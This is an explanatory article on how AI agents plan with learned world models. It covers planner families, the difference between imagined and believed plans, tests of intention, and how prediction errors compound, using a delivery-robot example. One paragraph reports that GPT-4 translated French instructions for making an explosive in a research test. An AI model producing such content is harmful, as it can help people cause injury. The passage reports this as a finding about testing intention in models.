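# Agents that plan with unverified world models and act on false beliefs

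## How an agent plans with a learned model of the world

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. A warehouse robot is an agent, and so is a language model that books train tickets through a web browser. Many agents choose their actions using a world model, a learned predictor of what follows from an action in a given situation. The agent runs several possible courses of action through the predictor, compares the predicted results and carries out the one with the best result. This reduces the need for trial and error, which in the physical world is slow and can break things. But some of the predictions the agent acts on are false, and many have never been checked against what really happens.

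The term "world model" is used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists video generators, learned simulators, and models that produce predictions and actions together among the things it can refer to. To plan, an agent needs a model that predicts what will follow from each action it is considering. A model trained on ordinary video instead learns what tends to come next, averaged over whatever the people in the footage were doing.

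### States, actions and returns

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn from rewards. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard definitions. A delivery robot with two routes to a room can illustrate them.

The *state* s is the part of the situation that affects what happens next. Here, the robot is standing in the lobby with a parcel. An *action* a is something the robot can do in that state. It can use the corridor, which always takes 10 minutes, or try a door. The trip takes 5 minutes if the door is open and 20 if it is locked, because the robot then has to turn back and go round. The *transition law* P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. This door is open 30% of the time, so for trying the door, P assigns probability 0.3 to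 arriving after 5 minutes and 0.7 to arriving after 20.

The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each step. The robot should be quick, so its reward is minus the minutes spent. The *return* is the total reward over an episode. Many formulations multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. The robot's trip is short enough to leave γ at 1. A *policy* π is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, for each situation.

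J(π) is the average return of policy π in the real environment. "Take the corridor" has J = −10, and "Try the door" has J = −(0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 20) = −15.5, so an agent that knew P would always take the corridor.

The robot cannot see the lock from the lobby. In most problems outside board games, the agent likewise observes only part of the state and has to infer the rest from what it has seen and done so far.

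### The planning loop

The robot does not know P. It has an estimate, P̂, and plans with that.

It starts by collecting data, which means records of a situation, an action and what came next. The records may come from its own trips, from human demonstrations or from other machines. Then it fits P̂ to them. The oldest method is to count:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = (times s′ followed a in s) / (times the agent took a in s)

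Suppose the robot keeps a single count for all the doors in the building and has found 19 out of 20 open. Its P̂ then gives a 0.95 probability that any door is open, including this one, which it has never tried and which a caretaker usually locks. Some pooling is unavoidable because, as Moerland and colleagues note, a table with a separate entry for every situation grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. Modern systems therefore fit a neural network to the records, and the network generalizes to similar situations that aren't in them.

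Next, the planner, the procedure that searches or samples possible courses of action, generates candidates. Here there are two. A robot arm whose command at each step consists of seven continuous numbers has infinitely many possible courses of action, so the planner can only sample them.

For each candidate action sequence, the agent produces a *rollout*. It feeds the current state and the first action into the model, gets a predicted next state, feeds that back in with the second action, and so on for H steps, where H is the planning horizon. Every prediction after the first starts from the previous prediction rather than from an observed state, so errors can build up.

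The agent then scores each rollout by adding up the predicted rewards or by measuring how close the last predicted state is to a goal. If it adds up rewards, the average score is the predicted return, Ĵ(π). For the door, the robot gets Ĵ = −(0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 20) = −5.75.

Finally, the agent acts. In the simplest version, it acts as though P̂ were P, which control engineers call certainty equivalence, and the robot heads for the door. The robot can add what it finds there to the data, and the loop starts again.

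| Route | Predicted minutes, using P̂ | True average minutes, using P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 10 | 10 |
| Door | 5.75 | 15.5 |

The robot expects to save 4.25 minutes by trying the door, but on average it loses 5.5. If p is the probability that the door is open, trying it takes an average of 20 − 15p minutes, which equals the corridor's 10 minutes when p is two thirds. The robot chooses wrongly because its estimate of 0.95 is above this break-even point and the true probability of 0.3 is below it. If the door had been open 70% of the time, the robot would have chosen correctly, even though its estimate would still have been wrong and untested.

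### Four families of planner

Planners differ mainly in when they do the planning and in what form the predictions take.

In one family of methods, the agent trains its policy on experience simulated by the world model, then follows that policy when it acts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991) an influential early approach. Its agent learned from each real step and then from extra steps generated by its model. A recent descendant is Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained to play the video game Minecraft in three phases (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). The world model first learned to predict 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The same network then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards. In the last phase, the policy practised only on the model's rollouts, scored by the learned reward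 predictor, without playing the actual game. In 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, the finished agent made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, compared with 11% for an imitator built on a pretrained vision-language model. It found a diamond in only 0.7% of episodes, but experienced humans need about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get one, and no earlier agent had done it from recorded data alone.

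In model-predictive control, the agent replans at every step. It plans a sequence of actions, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again. A false prediction about the fifth action may therefore do no harm, since the agent will have made four more observations before it gets there. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built at Meta. The team trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of robot video, 6,692 of them with matching records of the robots' actions. The models predict a compressed numerical description of the camera image rather than its pixels. The user supplies a picture of the desired end state, and the planner searches for the action sequence whose predicted final description is closest to that of the picture. It searches with the cross-entropy method, which draws many random sequences, keeps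 the best-scoring ones, draws new sequences near those, and repeats. Planning is faster when the model doesn't have to predict pixels. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning with V-JEPA 2-AC, an earlier model in the same line, takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a planner that generates images.

Tree search represents possible futures as a tree that branches at each choice, and spends most of its effort on the branches that look best so far. AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, was given the rules of the game to search with, so its model was correct by construction. MuZero, published in 2020, learned its own model, so the branches it searched were predictions that could be wrong. Some newer systems search with explicit rules again, but a language model writes those rules as a Python program after reading a description of the game. *Bridging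 the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models for language agents, describes a 2025 system of this type that matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on most of the games in its test.

The last family predicts in words. Li and colleagues distinguish between a language model that writes code to serve as the world model and one that itself predicts what a command, a click or a tool call will return. Code gives the same answer every time and people can inspect it, but someone has to be able to write down the rules. Nobody can do that for a web shop or a conversation, so the agent has to rely on the language model's own predictions.

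In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the whole planning loop to text-based household tasks, such as heating food in a simulated kitchen. They trained a language model as the world model, using expert demonstrations and the agent's own attempts so that it would also see unskilled actions. At each step, the agent decides how many steps ahead to imagine, if any. It alternates between proposing an action and having the world model predict the result, checks the imagined sequence for conflicts and dead ends, and then picks a real action. A 7-billion-parameter agent with no further training succeeded on 36% of the household tasks with this method, compared with 17% with ReAct, a standard method in which the agent reasons and acts without simulating the future.

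In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a language model on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, phones, websites and other software, and used a judge model to compare its predictions with the real outputs. The trained model scored 58.71 out of 100, the highest in the test, compared with 58.25 for GPT-5.4. Factual correctness was the weakest of the five qualities the judge scored, well behind correct format. This is a problem for a planner because a false prediction in the right format looks much like a true one.

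Many language agents never consult a separate world model. Li and colleagues report that some agents with access to one call it in fewer than 1% of episodes. To choose an action, these agents still need some expectation of its effects, but that expectation is inside the policy, where it is harder to inspect.

### Accurate on average, untested where it counts

In every family, a plan depends on *means-end links*, which are predictions that a particular action in a particular situation will bring about a particular result. For example, a robot may predict that going to this door from the lobby will get it to the room in 5 minutes. A *verified prediction* is one that somebody, or the agent itself, has compared with an observed outcome under relevantly similar conditions. Which conditions are relevantly similar depends on the prediction. The twenty doors the robot has already used are a fair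 test of how long it takes to roll through a doorway, but not of whether the caretaker has locked this one.

The robot's model is perfectly calibrated on those twenty trips, since it gave the door a 0.95 chance of being open and the door was open 95% of the time. World models are usually evaluated with averages like this over recorded situations, which cover only what some agent happened to do. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, show that a model can be exact on everything an agent encounters in use while all the uncertainty is about actions it never tries. Suppose instead that the door is open 90% of the time but P̂ gives 0.5. The robot then expects the door route to take 12.5 minutes, when on average it takes 6.5. It takes the corridor every day, its prediction about the corridor is always correct, and it never tests its false estimate for the door.

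The records also tend to lack information that a planning agent needs. *MLE-World* (2026) trains a language model to predict what a machine-learning program will output before anyone runs it, and deliberately keeps failed runs in the training data. A model that has seen only clean runs is least accurate on buggy programs, which are the ones a search most needs to weed out. Even carrying out an action does not always show whether it had the predicted effect. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which can change the state of a computer without producing any informative output. An agent that sees no error message has learned little about whether the file is gone.

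An average can also be high because the model gets the unimportant parts right. Li and colleagues give an example from a simulated web shop, where a predicted page can be nearly identical to the real one in wording and meaning but lack the item the agent was looking for. A prediction worded quite differently may include the item and lead the agent to the right click.

Average accuracy is still a good guide to which of several models to use. Zholus and colleagues found that the error of their models' rollouts on held-out recordings strongly predicted how well the models planned on robot tasks. Average accuracy is a much weaker guide to whether a given link in a given plan is true. Even so, untested links are not usually false. Hafner and colleagues gave one model video from all three regions of Minecraft but records of the players' actions from only one. In the other two regions, its predictions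 of the effects of actions still achieved 76% to 80% of the gain in image accuracy that a full set of action records brings.

How accurate a link needs to be depends on the choice it affects. Zhu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small error in P̂ can reverse the ranking of two actions, and that a P̂ which is wrong about every transition can still give the correct return for every policy. For example, if the door is open 66% of the time and P̂ gives 68%, the robot picks the slower route, but loses only a tenth of a minute. If P̂ always predicts that the robot will arrive at the left side of the room when it actually arrives at the right, every predicted arrival is wrong, but the error doesn't delay any deliveries.

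## The difference between imagining a plan and believing it

Before the delivery robot leaves the lobby, it simulates two trips, one along the corridor and one through the door. Both are *imagined plans*, courses of action that the agent has simulated without yet relying on their predicted results. When the robot sets off for the door, that trip becomes a *believed plan*, one whose predicted result the agent acts on. A planner for a robot arm may simulate thousands of action sequences before each movement and carry out only the beginning of one. False predictions about the others do no harm unless they lead the planner to reject a better sequence.

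### What changes when the agent commits

Committing to a plan doesn't change the prediction. P̂ gives the door a 0.95 chance of being open both while the planner compares routes and while the robot rolls towards the door. As Zhu notes, a world model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. Predicting whether the door is open doesn't require knowing whether the robot has decided to go through it, so the model has no place to record that decision. The planner makes the choice, often in a single line of code that picks the highest-scoring rollout, and the program can then delete the other rollouts.

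More depends on the prediction once the robot acts on it. While the robot is still comparing routes, it can correct a bad estimate without losing anything. Once it has set off, it is using up time and forgoing the corridor route. It may also have told the recipient to expect the parcel in 5 minutes and accepted another job to start right after the delivery. If the door is locked, the robot has wasted that time, the parcel will be late, and so will any job it accepted.

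Planners differ in how far they commit to a plan. In model-predictive control, the agent uses the later steps of a plan only to choose the first. Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent, never selects a rollout to follow. Each rollout shifts the policy slightly during training, and the finished policy contains no list of the predictions that shaped it.

A programmer could add a label for believed plans, but would first have to decide what the label means. Philosophers have long argued about how believing something differs from imagining it for people. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what distinguishes a belief from a fiction, since the mind can call up both.

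### Belief, imagination and action

On the standard account, a belief and a desire together cause an action that would satisfy the desire if the belief were true. Somebody who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge goes to the fridge. Imagining can also seem to cause action this way. A child who imagines she is standing in front of Santa Claus, and wants him to know what she would like, recites her list.

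David Velleman concluded that imagining, assuming and believing all motivate action in the same way. He cites a child who pretends to be an elephant, and Hume's example of a person in a metal cage high above the ground, who trembles despite knowing that the cage is secure. Velleman adds that the person may also cling to the bars. He thinks belief is special because the mind regulates it in ways designed to make it true. This doesn't distinguish the robot's two plans, because the rejected rollout and the chosen one both come from P̂, which training makes more accurate by fitting it to records of what happened.

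In *The Motivational Role of Belief*, Neil Van Leeuwen answers Velleman with the case of Josh, who learns by letter that he has inherited one of his uncle's two houses. If it is the beach house, Josh looks for deals on grills and surfboards, even if he also imagines living in the other house, which has rats. If it is the house with rats, he looks for an exterminator, even though he imagines the beach. He has the same two sets of ideas in both cases, but acts on the set he believes. Velleman could reply that imagining only sometimes motivates as belief does. Van Leeuwen accepts this, but points out that a fuller description of what belief does could then still distinguish it from imagining.

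Van Leeuwen holds that beliefs determine when imaginings guide action. Beliefs are available in every setting, while imaginings guide action only in some, such as a game. Recognizing that a game is going on requires a belief, and beliefs also influence the choice to play. As a boy, Van Leeuwen was fighting imaginary monsters when his friend Chris called out that he was stuck in the mud. Van Leeuwen told him to use his magic powers. When Chris said he was *really* stuck, Van Leeuwen forgot the monsters and went to help. He argues that the state that registers the game cannot itself be an imagining, because it would then need another state to register its own setting, and so on without end.

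An ordinary planner does not use a belief to distinguish planning from acting. The program calls the world model to plan and the motors to move, in an order that the programmer fixed. The robot therefore never confuses the two, but it also contains no belief about which one it is doing that anyone could examine.

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich see a less direct link between imagining and action. They think imaginings are held in a separate part of the mind and affect behaviour only by producing conditional beliefs. On their account, a child pretending to be a train believes that a train would make certain noises, and wants to behave as a train would. Van Leeuwen objects that somebody could pretend to be a student who shoots a professor over a bad grade without believing that a bad grade would make him do it. He says he has pretended to shoot people in games and has never had such a belief.

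This theory suits planning well, whether or not it explains pretence. A rollout is already a conditional, such as "if the robot tries the door, it will arrive in 5 minutes", and the robot can use it without believing that it has arrived. But the robot also has a conditional prediction for the corridor, so having such a prediction is not enough for the robot to believe a plan.

Most of the arguments have gone against Velleman. Sinhababu, in *Imagination and Belief*, calls several of them decisive and observes that even in games, people act on imagined means only up to a point. Children who make mud pies, for example, don't usually eat them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011, revised January 2026) still lists philosophers who disagree about whether imagination directly motivates pretend play. It also describes cases where something merely imagined affects behavior,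 as when somebody imagines a monster in a closet and then hesitates to open it.

The 2026 conference paper *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action* draws on the philosopher Joëlle Proust to try to revive the idea that imagining motivates action. It responds to Lucy O'Brien and Susanna Schellenberg, who argue that imaginings move people only with the help of beliefs, such as the belief that a chair can stand for a pail of water. On the paper's "Proustian" model, an imagined way of acting motivates someone who wants the result and is certain enough that the action will achieve it. This certainty can be a feeling rather than a belief. For example, someone drawing a dog for a friend may change approach when the friend frowns, while still believing that the drawing was accurate.

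An engineer could give each rollout a confidence score and have the agent act only on high ones, but agents often have good reason to act without much confidence. If the corridor is closed and a robot has to deliver a parcel, it should try a door that has only a 5% chance of being open when it has no better option. A high confidence score also doesn't show that anyone has checked the prediction. A planner can also use predictions to rule out options without relying on them to commit to a plan, as the method Active Epistemic Control does.

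### Replacing beliefs and desires with predictions

Predictive processing, a group of theories whose defenders include Karl Friston and Andy Clark, is a more radical proposal that tries to explain action without separate beliefs and desires. It holds that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and tries to reduce any mismatch, either by revising the prediction or by moving the body until the prediction comes true. On this view, a hungry rat expects not to be hungry, so it expects to press a lever for food, and that expectation causes it to press the lever.

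Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, reply that one state cannot do both jobs at once. To reach for a mug, the brain would have to predict that the hand is already there and hold on to this prediction while the senses report otherwise. The theories achieve this by giving the prediction more weight, or "precision", than the evidence. A simple version of the calculation is:

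estimated position = w × predicted position + (1 − w) × sensed position

If the mug is 30 cm away, the hand has not moved and the goal's weight w is 0.9, the estimate places the hand 27 cm closer to the mug than it is. Giving the goal more weight makes the estimate of the hand's position less accurate. But people can watch their hands as they move and correct a reach when something disturbs it. Yon and colleagues add that some people with addictions crave drugs they don't expect to enjoy, and that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to do things they believe have no effect. Both are hard to explain if wanting is a kind of expecting. Newer versions of the theory have separate predictions for states of the world and for possible actions, which could restore the distinction between wanting and expecting.

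The delivery robot uses P̂ for what is likely and a separate reward for what is desirable, so the desirability of an open door doesn't raise its estimate that the door is open. Planners can lose this protection when they work backwards from a desired outcome.

### Two formal definitions

Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, use the agent's intentions to mark the difference. Their agent has one database of beliefs and another of intended actions, each with a time. *Strong beliefs* do not depend on the agent's own plans. *Weak beliefs* are whatever follows when the agent adds its intentions to its strong beliefs. Their example is Bobby, a household robot with enough money for food or cleaning equipment but not both. Bobby strongly believes that it could buy either. Once it intends to buy food, it weakly believes that it will be able to cook later,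 and it can make further plans based on that belief. If it drops the intention, it must also drop the belief and the plans that depend on it.

In these terms, the delivery robot can hold a strong belief about what would happen if it tried the door. But it must intend to try the door before it weakly believes that it will soon be in the room.

The theory requires an agent that intends an action to weakly believe that the results will follow. For the preconditions, the agent only has to avoid believing that they don't hold. Bobby can plan a dinner on the assumption that the guests are coming, and cancel if it hears otherwise. This is practical for an agent that must plan before it knows everything, but it means that a series of plans can depend on an assumption nobody has checked. It can also have odd consequences. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food now and equipment later, and can afford both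 only by robbing a bank in between. The two intentions can still count as coherent, and the databases may then imply that Bobby will rob the bank.

Van Zee and colleagues leave out actions with uncertain effects, so Bobby never has to consider how likely a result is. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, allow for probabilities and ask which results are the agent's reasons for acting. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under a different action would make that action just as good. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

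The formal definition uses a causal model of the world as the agent believes it to be. Let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative and U the agent's utility. The agent intends the outcomes of a set of variables Y, in a set of circumstances W, if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed in W to the values it would have under π]

and no smaller part of Y or W would be enough.

In the lobby example, the robot expects the door route to take 5.75 minutes. Suppose the corridor were also guaranteed to take 5 minutes whenever the door is open. Because the robot believes the door is open with probability 0.95, it would then expect the corridor to take 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 10 = 5.25 minutes, and would have no reason to prefer the door. So the robot intends to arrive in 5 minutes through an open door. But the true probability is 0.3, which makes the door route take 15.5 minutes on average. The corridor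 takes 10 even without the guarantee, so the robot prefers the door only because its model overestimates the chance that the door is open.

Ward and colleagues illustrate the same dependence on belief with the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he believed they were two different people.

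Researchers can rarely read an agent's causal model, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test in which they fix an outcome in the environment and see whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. An agent that had always found the coin at the far end of the level in training ignored one placed right in front of it and ran on to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did respond to the coin's position.

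They also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin, so by this test it had intended to get the user an ambulance. But the test can give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach them. More likely, the extra sentence made it recognize what the text was about.

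Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with the formal definition if the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Agents with false world models most need their beliefs checked, but they generally won't respond optimally, so the proof doesn't cover them.

### How a learner could come to prefer workable plans

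A learning system might also learn the difference on its own. One hypothesis about the human brain starts from temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that moves the value of each situation towards the value of the one that follows it. If thoughts count as situations, a thought gains value when it tends to lead to something good.

Suppose a skier's daydreams lead to looking up trains one time in ten. Looking up trains leads to buying a ticket half the time, and a ticket leads to a day's skiing nine times in ten. If the day is worth 1, the ticket comes to be worth 0.9, looking up trains 0.45 and the daydream 0.045. Value rises with each step from the daydream towards a workable plan, which helps the new thought persist, and falls if the skier drifts back into the daydream.

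For the hypothesis to work, something in the brain has to differ systematically between workable plans and fantasies. People can usually tell which kind of thought they are having, so such a signal probably exists, but the hypothesis doesn't specify what it is. Vividness would be a poor guide, because picturing the slope brings skiing to mind more strongly than hunting for a bank card does, but hunting for the card is more likely to lead to a day's skiing. The hypothesis can also explain why people keep daydreaming, since fantasies are pleasant in themselves and sometimes turn into plans.

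An artificial agent could learn to value plans in the same way, but it would be learning what successful plans have looked like in the past. It would give a high value to a new plan that looked like those, even if the plan's assumptions about what its steps would achieve were false.

### World models hidden in a policy

In many trained agents, there is no separate world model to consult. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently capable agent contains one anyway. They consider agents that can pursue goals made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. Suppose the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then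 determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, this information comes from the agent's choices between goals. To find out how often the door is open, one could ask the robot to choose between finding it open on at most k of its next 100 tries and finding it open on more than k. The robot's first action has to show which goal it has chosen. A competent robot chooses the more likely one, so if the door is open 30% of the time, the robot switches goals when k is around 30. For an agent that can handle 101 subgoals with δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error in the estimated probability to about 0.07.

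Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow for, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The result does not extend to agents that care only about the next step, because such an agent can act optimally without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can only partly observe and to agents that choose partly at random. For agents that choose partly at random, the extension requires δ to be below one half.

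The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information but, as Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also recovers an approximation of the true probabilities, so it can't reveal what an agent gets wrong. To recover the agent's own model, mistakes included, they describe a variant that assumes the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. A delivery robot with a false estimate would switch goals when k was around 95.

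### Plans inside game-playing networks

Looking inside an agent's network can show whether the agent uses what it knows to plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a bad push can make the level unsolvable. The network has no explicit world model. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when it acted.

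The researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to look for plans. For each square on the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They did much better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the network had already computed this information. Together, the predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network began with a short route that turned out to be impossible and replaced it with a longer one. Its plans also improved when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving.

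To find out whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers built 200 levels with a short path, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They altered the network's activity so that it represented the squares on the short path as ones the agent would never step on, and the start of the long path as the way to go. The agent then took the long path 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer they altered, compared with 28% to 34% after random changes of similar size. In another 200 levels, they tried to make the agent push a box the long way round, which worked 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

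*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) gives another example of behaviour depending on an internal plan. A Sokoban network failed on a 40-by-40 level because the activity that encoded its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers adjusted the network's weights so that the activity travelled further, the network solved the level.

Work on chess networks shows that an agent can represent a plan without acting on it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes earlier work by Jenner and colleagues, who tested the network Leela on chess puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead. They found that Leela represents future moves in the solutions and that interfering with these representations has an unusually large effect on its output. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that Leela can process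 information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot with the position, and that it considers several lines of play, of which it can follow only one. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tendencies that a chess network has learned in training can override its look-ahead, so it may not play a good line even when it has found one.

### Observations that would show belief

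The most direct evidence that an agent believes a plan would come from changing only the predicted result inside the agent. If lowering the robot's estimate for the door from 0.95 to 0.5 makes it take the corridor, it was relying on that estimate. The Sokoban experiments come close to this, but they changed where the network planned to go or push a box, not only what it predicted would happen as a result. They are therefore good evidence that the network acts on its plans, but weaker evidence that it relies on any single prediction about what an action will achieve.

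A researcher who can't examine the agent's internals can instead bring about the result by other means, as Ward and colleagues suggest, and see whether the agent still acts the same way. If the robot learns that a colleague has already delivered the parcel and still heads for the door, it was not going there to deliver the parcel. This test works only if the agent knows about the change.

Other evidence comes from the commitments an agent makes based on the predicted outcome. A robot that promises the parcel in 5 minutes and accepts a second job beyond the door is treating its arrival as settled. If it cancels the promise and the job when it gives up on the door, both depended on that plan. If a detailed rollout leads to no such commitments, it could be one of many futures the planner has considered.

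Going to the door is weaker evidence, because the robot might be going there to check whether it is open. In that case, it would leave time for the corridor and wouldn't promise the parcel in 5 minutes.

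## How small prediction errors grow over a long plan

The delivery robot's plan depended on one uncertain prediction, whether a door was open, but longer plans depend on many. A three-second rollout of a drone's flight, at 20 predictions a second, is a chain of 60 predictions. Errors tend to grow along the chain, so a model that is nearly perfect one step ahead can be useless 50 steps ahead. Researchers call this growth *compounding error*.

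### Why a model fails on its own outputs

During ordinary training, the model predicts each next state from a recorded state, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the model. Because every prediction starts from recorded data, a mistake in one doesn't carry over into the next.

A rollout starts from a real state, and the model makes each later prediction from the one before it. *SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects a model of a drone's flight. Suppose the first prediction puts the drone 2 cm too far left. The second prediction starts from that wrong position and adds a new error. After enough steps, the predicted drone may be at an angle or speed that never occurred in the training data, so the model has no examples of what happens next.

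*Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (Talvitie, 2014) shows how quickly small prediction errors can ruin a rollout. The example is a toy game called Mini-Golf, played on a screen of 20 by 3 black or white pixels. The player can hit the ball once. It flies right, knocks down a wall, bounces back to the left edge and heads right again. It then either crosses a pit and earns a point or falls in, depending on the position of a sliding cover. The player only has to choose when to hit the ball, but needs a long rollout to find the right moment.

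Talvitie's model predicts each pixel from the 7-by-3 patch around it in the last two frames. A 9-by-3 patch would be enough for perfect predictions. The smaller patch around a pixel next to the ball doesn't show whether the ball is about to bounce off the wall, so the model gives that pixel some chance of turning black. Sooner or later, a stray black pixel appears in a rollout. Real frames never contain one, so the model has learned nothing about what should happen around it. More stray pixels follow, and soon the picture no longer shows whether the ball will get across. Agents that planned with such models did no better than agents that acted at random.

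Talvitie's remedy, "hallucinated replay", trains the model on its own mistakes. It replaces one of the recent frames in a recorded sequence with the model's prediction of that frame, then trains the model to predict the real frame that came next. The retrained model still produced stray pixels, but it now predicted that a lone black pixel would turn white again. Agents using it played almost perfectly. The model's predictions from real frames were no more accurate than before, so the improvement came from better predictions from frames that never occur in the game.

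Hallucinated replay can do harm in an environment with random events. Suppose the records show a robot finding a door locked, but the model's sampled prediction has the door open. Training would then teach the model that a robot in front of an open door has to turn back.

### When errors grow and when they fade

How fast an error grows depends partly on how the model carries existing errors into its next prediction. When a model predicts the path of a marble released in a bowl, a small error in the starting position soon stops mattering because the marble settles at the bottom anyway. For a pencil balanced on its tip, a small error in the starting angle can make the model predict a fall in the wrong direction.

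*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a short proof of how these effects combine. Suppose each prediction adds at most 1 cm of new error, and the model multiplies any difference between two starting positions by at most L. Then:

error after the next step ≤ L × (error so far) + 1 cm

Starting from no error and repeating this gives the following limits.

| L | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
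| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 8.8 cm | 9.9 cm |
| 1 | 20 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 57 cm | 11.6 m |

All three models are equally accurate one step ahead. The error levels off when L is below 1 and grows exponentially when L is above 1. These are upper limits, and in practice errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Contact between objects is especially difficult to predict, because a gripper that is 1 cm off may miss a handle altogether. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists such sudden changes as one reason long rollouts are unreliable in contact-heavy tasks.

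### The simulation lemma

A planner compares predicted returns, so the error that matters is the gap between Ĵ(π) and J(π). The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in research on exploration, bounds this gap. The version here assumes that every reward is between 0 and 1, that the agent knows the reward function, and that the total variation distance between P and P̂ is never more than ε. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

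Imagine following the same policy twice from the same starting state, once in the real environment and once in the model.

1. Both runs start in the same state, so the first reward is the same.
2. As long as the runs are in the same state, their random outcomes can be paired so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. Each step therefore adds at most ε to the chance that they have separated. After t steps, that chance is at most tε.
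3. Once the runs have separated, their rewards at any step can differ by at most 1. The average rewards after t steps therefore differ by at most tε.
4. Adding this up over all H rewards gives

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ε × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = ε·H(H − 1)/2

The limit grows roughly with the square of the horizon because an early mistake can affect every later reward. If ε is 0.01, the limit is 1.9 out of a possible 20 at H = 20, and 12.25 out of 50 at H = 50. At H = 200, it is 199, which is barely tighter than the limit of 200 we already have because the return must be between 0 and 200.

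Step 2 overcounts, which is part of the problem. After 150 steps, tε is 1.5, but a probability cannot exceed 1. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) instead track the probability that the runs have not yet diverged, which is at least (1 − ε)^t. This lowers the limits for the three horizons to 1.79, 10.5 and 113.4.

The correction matters more when there is no fixed horizon and the agent discounts later rewards by γ. With exact rewards, the two limits are:

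original: γε/(1 − γ)²

Lobel and Parr: 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

| γ | Highest possible return | Original limit, ε = 0.01 | Lobel and Parr's limit, ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The original limit on the error in predicted return can be many times the highest possible return. Lobel and Parr's limit never exceeds the highest possible return, and they prove that no better limit holds in every case. Their proof uses a pair of worlds much like the real machine and the model in this example. A machine earns 1 point per step while it runs, and has a 1% chance at each step of breaking down for good. A model that leaves out breakdowns but is otherwise correct predicts 200 points over 200 steps, while the real average is 86.6.

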